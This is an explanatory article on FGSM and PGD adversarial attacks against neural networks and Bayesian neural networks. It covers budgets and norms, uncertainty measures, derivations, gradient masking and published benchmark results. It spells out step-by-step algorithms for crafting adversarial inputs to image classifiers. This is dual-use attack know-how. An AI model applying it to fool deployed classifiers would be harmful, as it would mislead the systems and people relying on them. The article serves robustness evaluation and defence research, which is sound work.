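# FGSM and PGD attacks on Bayesian models: how they work, why they target the predictive mean, and what they leave untested

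## Adversarial inputs and Bayesian predictions

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) search for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a machine-learning model err. Both follow the gradient of the model's loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is) with respect to the input. Researchers built them for ordinary neural networks, which have one fixed set of weights. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over its weights, and it predicts by averaging the outputs from many sets of weights. The spread among those outputs also measures how much uncertainty about an input the training data leave unresolved. Some researchers once thought these properties made BNNs naturally robust. What FGSM and PGD can show about a BNN depends on what the attacker is allowed to do and on what the model outputs.

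### The attacker and the budget

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks by when they happen. A poisoning attack corrupts training, for instance by adding bad examples to the data. An evasion attack, such as FGSM or PGD, leaves the trained model alone and alters its input at prediction time. Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. By 2004 researchers had shown that small edits to an email could defeat the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", found the same weakness in deep networks that classify images.

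In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers, while a white-box attacker knows everything about the system. For a Bayesian model, that includes the distribution over the weights. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model, its prior and its posterior (terms explained below). *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker can sample freely from the posterior. Few real attackers know this much, but evaluators assume it to measure the worst case.

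Now the definition. Let $x$ be an input with true label $y$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the attacker adds. Then $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if the model gives it a label other than $y$ and

$$\|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. Definitions of an adversarial example vary. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, remark that no precise definition exists, and that the most common one also requires the model to give a wrong answer with a high score. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the change, which is sensible, since otherwise the attack did not cause the error. Croce, Andriushchenko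 and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, state that the true label should stay the same for every change within the budget, since a model that answers "dog" is not wrong if the attacker has repainted a cat as a dog.

The two most common norms are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity norm of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single feature, so an L-infinity attacker may alter every pixel of an image, but each by at most $\epsilon$. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 attacker may spread the change across many features or concentrate it in one, as long as this length is at most $\epsilon$. The inputs allowed under either norm form a "ball" around $x$, which for L-infinity is a cube.

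Take an image whose colour values run from 0 to 255, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A common L-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. It lets the attacker move each red, green and blue value by at most 8 steps, so that a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Croce and colleagues use this budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and an L2 budget of 0.5 for the same images. The two are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 produces a change of L2 length

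$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74,$$

more than three times the L2 budget. Conversely, the L2 attacker may move one value by 127 steps, which the L-infinity rule forbids. The gap widens with resolution. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) puts the worst-case L2 length of a budget of only 3/255 at about 5. A robustness figure without its norm and budget therefore means very little.

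Calling such changes imperceptible, as papers often do, is an overstatement at 8/255. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers identified images perturbed by this amount more than 80% of the time, though they did poorly at the smallest budgets. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compared images before and after an attack of this size using two standard measures of visual similarity. The change was of the same order as cropping two pixels and resizing, which is small but sometimes visible on close inspection. Budgets also depend on the data. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, Feng and colleagues use the customary 0.3, or about 76 steps of grey. Anyone can see a change that large, but the digit stays legible, which is all the definition requires.

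### What a Bayesian model predicts

Training an ordinary network produces one weight vector $w$. The Bayesian approach starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $D$ to give the posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which puts more probability on weights that fit the data well. A posterior draw is one weight vector sampled from this distribution, and it defines an ordinary network with its own predictions and gradients.

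For a new input $x$, the model does not choose among these networks. It weighs them all, and the result is the posterior predictive distribution (PPD):

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t).$$

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so practitioners approximate it with the average on the right, over $T$ posterior draws $w_1, \dots, w_T$. Feng and colleagues, for example, average 100 draws when they report a BNN's accuracy.

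The predictive mean is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution (PPD). In regression, it is the expected value of $y$, which one estimates by averaging the expected value of $y$ under each posterior draw. In classification, it is the vector of class probabilities averaged over the draws, and the model predicts the class with the highest average probability. If three draws give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the predictive mean for "cat" is 0.6.

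The predictive mean leaves out different information in regression and classification. In regression, two posterior predictive distributions (PPDs) can have the same mean but very different widths. In classification, the averaged probabilities are the whole PPD for a given input, but they don't show whether the individual posterior draws agreed.

Several methods produce the draws. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights, guided by the gradient of the posterior's log density, and records weight vectors whose distribution approaches the exact posterior as the run gets longer. Variational inference finds the distribution closest to the posterior within a simple family, often one with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and samples from it. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off units of the network at prediction time, as ordinary dropout does in training, and treats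 each pass as one draw.

These methods differ a good deal in quality. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the reference standard, but according to Feng and colleagues, it is practical only for models with up to a few hundred thousand parameters. Methods that need less compute scale to larger models but approximate the posterior less well. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey, explains that common variational approximations and Monte Carlo dropout both concentrate around a single mode of the posterior, one cluster of similar solutions, when the true posterior has many. Their draws are therefore too similar and understate how uncertain the model ought to be. So an experiment on "a BNN" nearly always tests a BNN together with some approximation, and a failure may come from either.

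### Two kinds of uncertainty

Smith and Gal give the example of a model that predicts coin flips. Its best prediction remains 50/50 however much data it sees. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise in the data and would remain even if one knew the right weights. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right weights, and it can be reduced with more data. When it is present, different posterior draws give different answers.

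The usual way to separate the two starts from entropy. For class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c ,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged probabilities, known as the predictive entropy, serves as a measure of total uncertainty. With $p_w$ for the class probabilities that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the input, it splits as follows:

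$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p_w]\big)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big]}_{\text{expected entropy (aleatoric)}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y;w)}_{\text{mutual information (epistemic)}}$$

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the aleatoric term by first fixing the weights. No doubt about the weights then remains, so any entropy in that network's prediction must come from the data. Because nobody knows the right weights, one averages this entropy over the posterior. Subtracting the average from the predictive entropy leaves the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much one would learn about the weights by seeing the true label. If all the networks make the same prediction, the label can't help distinguish between them. Neither term can be negative, so the mutual information can never exceed the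 predictive entropy.

A case with two classes and two draws shows what the split adds. Suppose that for one image both draws give 50/50, and that for another image one draw gives 99/1 and the other 1/99. With natural logarithms, the quantities come out like this:

| Draws | Averaged probabilities | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
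| 99/1 and 1/99 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The two pairs have the same average, so any quantity computed from the average alone is also the same. The 50/50 pair might come from a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, where both networks agree that the image is ambiguous. The 99/1 pair comes from two networks that are each almost certain but contradict each other. If the draws were completely certain (100/0 and 0/100), the expected entropy would be zero and all of the predictive entropy, $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, would come from disagreement. This is a corner case in the analysis in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026).

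Some known weaknesses of the split matter when it is estimated from only a few draws. Christensen and colleagues point out that estimates of mutual information from a finite number of draws are too low on average. The estimate also moves in jumps when the draws are confident. With ten completely certain draws, the smallest possible disagreement is one draw that differs from the other nine, which gives averaged probabilities of 90/10 and a mutual information of 0.325. The estimate cannot fall between 0 and 0.325 unless some draw becomes less certain, so the two terms do not vary independently for confident predictions.

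*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) also objects to the measure itself. It calls the entropy split the most widely used one, but notes that mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance, where an epistemic measure surely should be. It recommends splitting the variance of each class probability instead. Both measures lead to the same conclusion about the two pairs above. By the variance measure, 0.24 of the 99/1 pair's total of 0.25 is epistemic, and none of the 50/50 pair's is. Smith and Gal show that the variance across draws is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which explains why the two measures often agree.

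Regression measures uncertainty with variance. The total variance of the prediction equals the average noise variance within the draws plus the variance of the draws' means. If two draws predict 2 and 4, each with noise variance 1, the predictive mean is 3 and the total variance is 2, half from noise and half from disagreement.

### A label, an abstention, a flag

A Bayesian classifier's output has three common uses. The plainest is to read off a label, the class with the largest averaged probability.

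Another is to decide whether to answer at all. In selective prediction, the model gives its label only if an uncertainty score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise abstains, perhaps so that a person can look at the case. Feng and colleagues use predictive entropy as the score. The model would abstain on both images in the table under any threshold below 0.693, which seems right, since it has no good answer for either.

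Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection also compares an uncertainty score with a threshold, but it tests whether the input resembles the training data. A classifier of handwritten digits has no correct label for a picture of a shoe, so it should flag the picture. The choice of score matters more here. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that predictive entropy can mislead, because an ambiguous but ordinary digit also scores high. Mutual information would flag the 99/1 pair but not the 50/50 pair.

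Robust accuracy is the standard measure of a model's label predictions under attack. Croce and colleagues define it as the fraction of data points that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so evaluators run an attack and measure the fraction of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss adversarial examples. A weak or badly tuned attack can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

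For a BNN, Feng and colleagues count an attacked input as correctly classified when the true class has the largest probability, averaged over random draws. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from their benchmark, partly because such a classifier can label the same input differently from one run to the next. A BNN that samples new weights for every prediction is randomised in this sense. Averaging more draws makes the label steadier, but it can still change for an input close to the boundary between two classes.

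## The fast gradient sign method

Before FGSM, finding an adversarial example meant solving an optimisation problem for every image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network give image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise

$$c\,\|r\| + L(x+r,\, l)$$

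while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Here $L$ is the loss, and they searched over the weight $c$ for a small change that still produced the label $l$.

Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded on every image they tried. On MNIST, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) cut accuracy to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits barely readable, only cut it to 51%. The altered images also fooled other networks, though less reliably. When the researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set, one network misclassified 5.9% of the images altered to fool the other, and 43% once the changes were scaled up to 0.1 per pixel. Gaussian noise of that size caused an error rate of 2.7%.

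They suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, scattered among ordinary inputs much as the rational numbers are among the reals. Every image would have an adversarial example nearby, but a randomly drawn input would almost never be one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, doubted this explanation because adversarial examples transfer between networks, and two networks trained on different data seemed unlikely to have pockets in the same places. They proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Popular components such as the rectified linear unit, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, are piecewise linear, and designers choose them because they make training easier. If a network is nearly linear around an input, an attacker can compute the best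 perturbation from a single gradient, without searching.

### Deriving the step

Write $g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its entry $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as feature $i$ increases. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \;\approx\; L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible with every $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$. Since the L-infinity budget limits each feature separately, each term can be maximised by itself. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $+\epsilon$, and where it is negative, $-\epsilon$. Either way the term equals $\epsilon |g_i|$. Together these choices give the FGSM formula and the gain it achieves in the linear approximation:

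$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain} = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

The attacker passes the input through the network and computes the loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the true label. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker adds $\epsilon$ times the sign of each gradient entry to the corresponding input value and clips any result outside the valid range. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

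An L2 budget ties the features together, because a large change to one leaves less for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$ is at most $\|g\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, and it reaches that value when $\delta$ points along the gradient. The L2 version is therefore

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2 .$$

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that, to first order, the gain is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of L-infinity is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

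For a loss gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and a budget of 0.1, the L-infinity step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which increases the loss by 0.071 to first order. The L2 step is about (0.093, −0.037, 0.002), which increases it by 0.054. FGSM moves the third feature as far as the first, although the loss hardly depends on it, because the L-infinity budget limits each feature separately and moving one leaves the others just as free to move.

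*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) treats this as a defect, since the step no longer points along the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient $g$ is $\|g\|_1 / (\sqrt{k}\,\|g\|_2)$, where $k$ is the number of non-zero entries in $g$. In the example it is 0.76. If a single entry dominated a gradient with 3,072 non-zero entries, it could fall to about 0.02. But if the loss is linear, no other perturbation within the L-infinity bound increases it more, so the objection matters only where the loss is curved.

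The formula so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. To push the model towards a particular label $y_{\text{target}}$, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead, which turns the plus into a minus:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y_{\text{target}})\big).$$

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, often target the class with the lowest predicted probability. Both versions can also be applied to inputs other than images. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) uses them against networks that identify devices from their radio signals.

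FGSM moves every feature with a non-zero gradient by the full $\epsilon$ (apart from clipping), even if a tenth of that would have been enough. The search by Szegedy and colleagues instead looks for the smallest change that works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

### A classifier with 1,000 weights

The linear argument is easiest to see in a logistic classifier, which computes a logit $z = w^\top x + b$ and converts it to a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ of the positive class. Suppose the classifier has 1,000 weights, each +0.01 or −0.01, and the logit is 2 for some input of the positive class. The classifier then assigns the correct class a probability of 0.88.

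The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $-(1-p)\,w$, so FGSM lowers each feature that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, and ignoring clipping, every feature lowers the logit by 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. That is negligible for one feature, but there are 1,000 of them, and they all push the same way:

$$\Delta z = -\epsilon\,\|w\|_1 = -0.25 \times 1000 \times 0.01 = -2.5 .$$

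The logit falls to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so the classifier now gives the wrong label.

If every feature instead moves by the same 0.25 but with a random sign, each still shifts the logit by 0.0025, but about half of the shifts go up and half go down, so they mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is $0.0025 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.08$, so a typical random change leaves the probability between 0.87 and 0.89. Bringing the logit down to zero would take a fluctuation of about 25 standard deviations. So even a purely linear model can withstand heavy noise and still fail against a chosen perturbation of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues had seen this contrast in their networks.

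Under an L2 budget of 0.25, even the best attack would lower the logit by only 0.08.

Goodfellow and colleagues show more generally that if a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the worst perturbation of at most $\epsilon$ per input changes its output by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the output therefore grows with $n$, even though the limit on each input's change stays the same. With 10 inputs instead of 1,000, the attack above would have lowered the logit by 0.025.

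Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct one step of this argument. Networks are usually initialised to keep the variance of their signals steady from layer to layer, so a unit's weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as its number of inputs $n$ grows. The effect of the worst perturbation then grows with $\sqrt{n}$, not $n$. In the example, going from 1,000 to 4,000 inputs would halve the weights to 0.005, so the drop in the logit would double to 5 instead of quadrupling to 10. The effect of random signs would stay at 0.08. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the square-root growth for many common architectures at initialisation. In their experiments it persists after training, though stronger regularisation weakens it.

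### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on neural networks of the time. In the table, "confidence" means the average probability that a model gave to its wrong answers.

| Model | Data | $\epsilon$ | Error under FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
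| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Maxout networks are built from piecewise linear units. The CIFAR-10 budget is not comparable with the 8/255 now in use, because preprocessing had changed the scale of the images. In the paper's best-known illustration, the image classifier GoogLeNet labels a panda as a gibbon after an FGSM step of 0.007.

These are historical figures for small, undefended models, but two of the results bear on uncertainty. A radial basis function network, which gives a class a high probability only near a centre it has learned, misclassified more than half of the attacked digits. Its average confidence was 1.2% on those errors, compared with 60.6% on clean images. The maxout network was wrong more often and almost certain of its mistakes, a difference in confidence that error rates don't measure.

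Goodfellow and colleagues also ran an early test of the idea that each network has its own quirks, which averaging over many networks would remove. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random seeds and attacked the whole ensemble, which then had an error rate of 91.1%. A perturbation computed for just one member still gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%. Such an ensemble is not a sample from a posterior, but the result gives little reason to expect protection from averaging alone.

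The evidence for the linear explanation is good but incomplete. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ along the FGSM direction for one digit, the scores of the ten classes changed almost linearly. The wrong label held over a wide range of $\epsilon$, so the adversarial examples don't appear to be confined to a small pocket. On adversarial examples that fooled both the maxout network and softmax regression, which is a linear model, softmax regression predicted the same wrong class as maxout 84.6% of the time. The radial basis function network agreed with maxout on only 54.3% of the examples that fooled both it and maxout. These results suggest that different networks learn something close to a shared linear classifier, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that this doesn't account for every shared mistake.

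### Where one step is exact, and where it fails

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the L-infinity ball. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, a step of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

"Exact" here describes the perturbation, not the predicted rise in loss. In the 1,000-weight example, the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.30, but the loss actually rises by 0.85. This error does not affect the choice of perturbation, because the loss depends on the input only through the logit, and the perturbation that lowers the logit most also raises the loss most. With three or more classes, the perturbation is not always exact, even for a linear model, because the gradient's direction changes with the class probabilities as the input moves.

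Deep networks are further from the ideal. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Kurakin and colleagues report FGSM error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 steps of the 0-to-255 scale. Repeating a small targeted step many times fooled the network on more than 99% of images. They also found another sign of curvature. Under a single targeted step, an undefended network's accuracy rose from 27.2% at a budget of 8 to 29.5% at a budget of 16. A perfect attack can't get weaker as its budget grows, because everything allowed at 8 is also allowed at 16, so the longer step must have gone past adversarial examples that lay closer in.

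Training a network on single-step attacks can make a single-step test greatly overstate its robustness. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, was one of the first uses of FGSM, and it cut the maxout network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues trained a network against single targeted steps. At a budget of 8, the network classified 74.5% of images correctly after one such step, but only 3.0% when the step was repeated.

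Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that the loss of that network curved sharply around the data, so the gradient at an input was a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. The cosine similarity between one-step and many-step perturbations had dropped from 0.13 to 0.02. Small gradients did not explain the attack's failure, since they were larger on average than those of an undefended network (0.17 against 0.10). Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the one-step attack considerably stronger. The original attack's failure was a form of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist.

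The failure can happen suddenly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 and tested it against ten-step PGD. Accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one pass through the training data and the next, while the network still classified FGSM examples correctly. More frequent checks showed that the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 batches. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% over the same period, so an ordinary training log would not have shown the failure.

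In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained such a network with steps of 8/255, then attacked it along the FGSM direction with steps of other sizes. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The adversarial examples lay along the FGSM direction, but the full 8/255 step went past them.

In networks like this, accuracy on FGSM examples can even exceed accuracy on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues observed this on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and they thought that the network had learned to infer the label from the predictable pattern left by the step. They advised evaluators to use the model's own predicted label instead. Teymourian and colleagues argue that the effect arises because training widens the correctly classified region around the points that FGSM reaches. Both accounts may be partly right,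 but under either one, higher accuracy under attack than on clean images shows that the attack was not a proper test of the model.

### Only the sign

FGSM discards the size of the gradient. In the 1,000-weight example, each entry is about 0.0012, and the attack would produce the same perturbation if each were a billionth of that. A small gradient therefore doesn't protect a model by itself. The step doesn't need an accurate gradient either, only mostly correct signs. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses this to skip the backward pass, estimating the gradient's direction with a linear formula from the activations of one layer.

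When the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged and the evaluator records a correct classification.

Rounding can produce such zeros in a model that is not robust at all. Multiplying all the weights of the example classifier, and its bias, by the same positive number doesn't change any input's label, so the classifier stays just as easy to fool. With a factor of 5, the logit of 2 becomes 10 and the entries of the gradient shrink to about 0.000002, but FGSM still works and takes the logit to −2.5. With a factor of 10, the logit becomes 20, and the probability differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, too little for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent. If the software rounds $p$ to 1 before it computes $1-p$, the gradient is exactly zero and the attack does nothing.

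Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published defence. For a network with several classes and logits $z_i$, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

and every coefficient goes to zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. In the CIFAR-10 model they examined, nearly all entries of the gradient were zero, and PGD, which relies on the same gradient, achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no label, restored the attack. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, add that rounding errors can spoil a gradient before it vanishes altogether. They rescale the logits at each step according to the gap between the two largest.

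This can happen without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard gradient attacks failed on the three convolutional networks, which appeared to keep some robustness even against changes of unlimited size. That robustness could not be real, because an attacker with no limit can replace a blank bubble with a filled one. The computed gradients were zero because of numerical instability. The attacks worked when they used a loss based on the difference between the logits, which doesn't flatten out when the model is confident.

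Averaging can also produce zero gradients. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) attack a BNN by averaging the gradient over posterior draws and then taking the sign. They prove that this average is exactly zero under idealised conditions. If it were small but nonzero, FGSM could still use its signs.

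## Projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original input, and takes a single step that uses the whole perturbation budget. Where the loss curves, that gradient soon points the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

The forerunner of PGD is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). The method changes every colour value by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then clips the result, so that no value leaves the scale or ends up more than $\epsilon$ from its original, and repeats. Kurakin and colleagues ran slightly more steps than a value needs to move by $\epsilon$, for instance 10 steps for $\epsilon = 8$. On ImageNet, with $\epsilon$ below 48, the method fooled a standard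 network more often than FGSM did, and with finer changes.

### Attack and defence in one formula

PGD became the usual test through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, w)\Big].$$

For the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. For the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights $w$ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data.

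If the inner maximum for an input is below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the true class keeps a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so that input has no adversarial example. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. An attack returns the loss at one point, and the true maximum may be higher.

For each batch of training data, standard adversarial training runs PGD against the current weights to raise the loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Danskin's theorem justifies this update because it shows that the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the input that maximizes it. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold here, because rectified linear units aren't differentiable at zero and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments,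 the loss on attacked examples still fell steadily.

Training against PGD requires a larger network and lowers accuracy on clean images. Small networks trained this way ended up predicting one class for every input. A much wider CIFAR-10 network did learn, but its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. It classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255.

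### The algorithm line by line

PGD needs a budget $\epsilon$, a step size $\alpha$, a number of steps and a number of runs.

1. Start at a random point within the budget. For L-infinity, add to each feature a number drawn uniformly from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and clip the result to the valid range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, $g = \nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)$, where $y$ is the true label of the original input.
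3. Take a step uphill. For L-infinity, $z = x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. For L2, $z = x^{(t)} + \alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$.
4. Project $z$ onto the budget, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed point. For L-infinity, clip each feature to the interval from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$. For L2, if $z - x$ is longer than $\epsilon$, rescale it to length $\epsilon$, which gives $x + \epsilon\,(z-x)/\|z-x\|_2$.
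5. Clip each feature to its valid range, such as 0 to 1 for pixels.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps. Then restart from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any run produces a wrong label.

Under a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 117 and the step size is 2. Six steps upward would take it to 129, but the projection puts it back at 128. If the gradient later changes sign, the value comes down again, which can't happen in FGSM. The clipping in step 5 never takes a feature outside the budget, because the original value is valid and clipping only moves the feature closer to it.

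PGD with one step of size $\epsilon$ and no random start is FGSM. Chan (2020), in a university lecture, derives PGD by repeatedly solving FGSM's linear problem, each time around the current point.

Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss in an untargeted attack. Optimisation theory usually deals with minimising, so Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss, which is equivalent. The name fits targeted attacks directly, because they lower the loss for a chosen wrong label.

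### A loss with a bend

Suppose an input has a single feature, the attacker may change it by any $d$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

$$L(d) = d - 2d^2, \qquad L'(d) = 1 - 4d .$$

At $d = 0$ the loss is 0 and the gradient is 1, so FGSM moves the full allowed distance to $d = 1$. The linear approximation gives a loss of 1 there, but the actual loss is $1 - 2 = -1$, which is lower than before the attack.

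Starting at 0 with steps of 0.05, PGD moves to 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. At 0.25 the gradient is zero and the attack stops, with a loss of $0.25 - 0.125 = 0.125$, the highest in the budget. The projection has no effect here because the best perturbation lies well inside the budget.

Suppose the model gives a wrong label whenever the loss exceeds 0.1. The adversarial examples then lie between $d \approx 0.14$ and $d \approx 0.36$. PGD reaches one at its third step, but FGSM steps past all of them, so the evaluator records a correct classification.

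PGD can fail here too if its step size or number of steps is poorly chosen. With steps of 1, it jumps back and forth between $d = 0$ and $d = 1$ and does no better than FGSM. Ten steps of 0.01 only reach $d = 0.1$, where the loss is 0.08, just short of an error. Steps of 0.1 end in a cycle between 0.2 and 0.3, where the loss is 0.12, which is enough to cause an error. This loss has only one peak. If there were a higher peak at some negative $d$, PGD started at 0 would never reach it, and a random start on the other side would be needed.

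### Steps, restarts and the choice of loss

Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained MNIST network with increasing effort, always with a budget of 0.3:

| Attack | Steps | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The same CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

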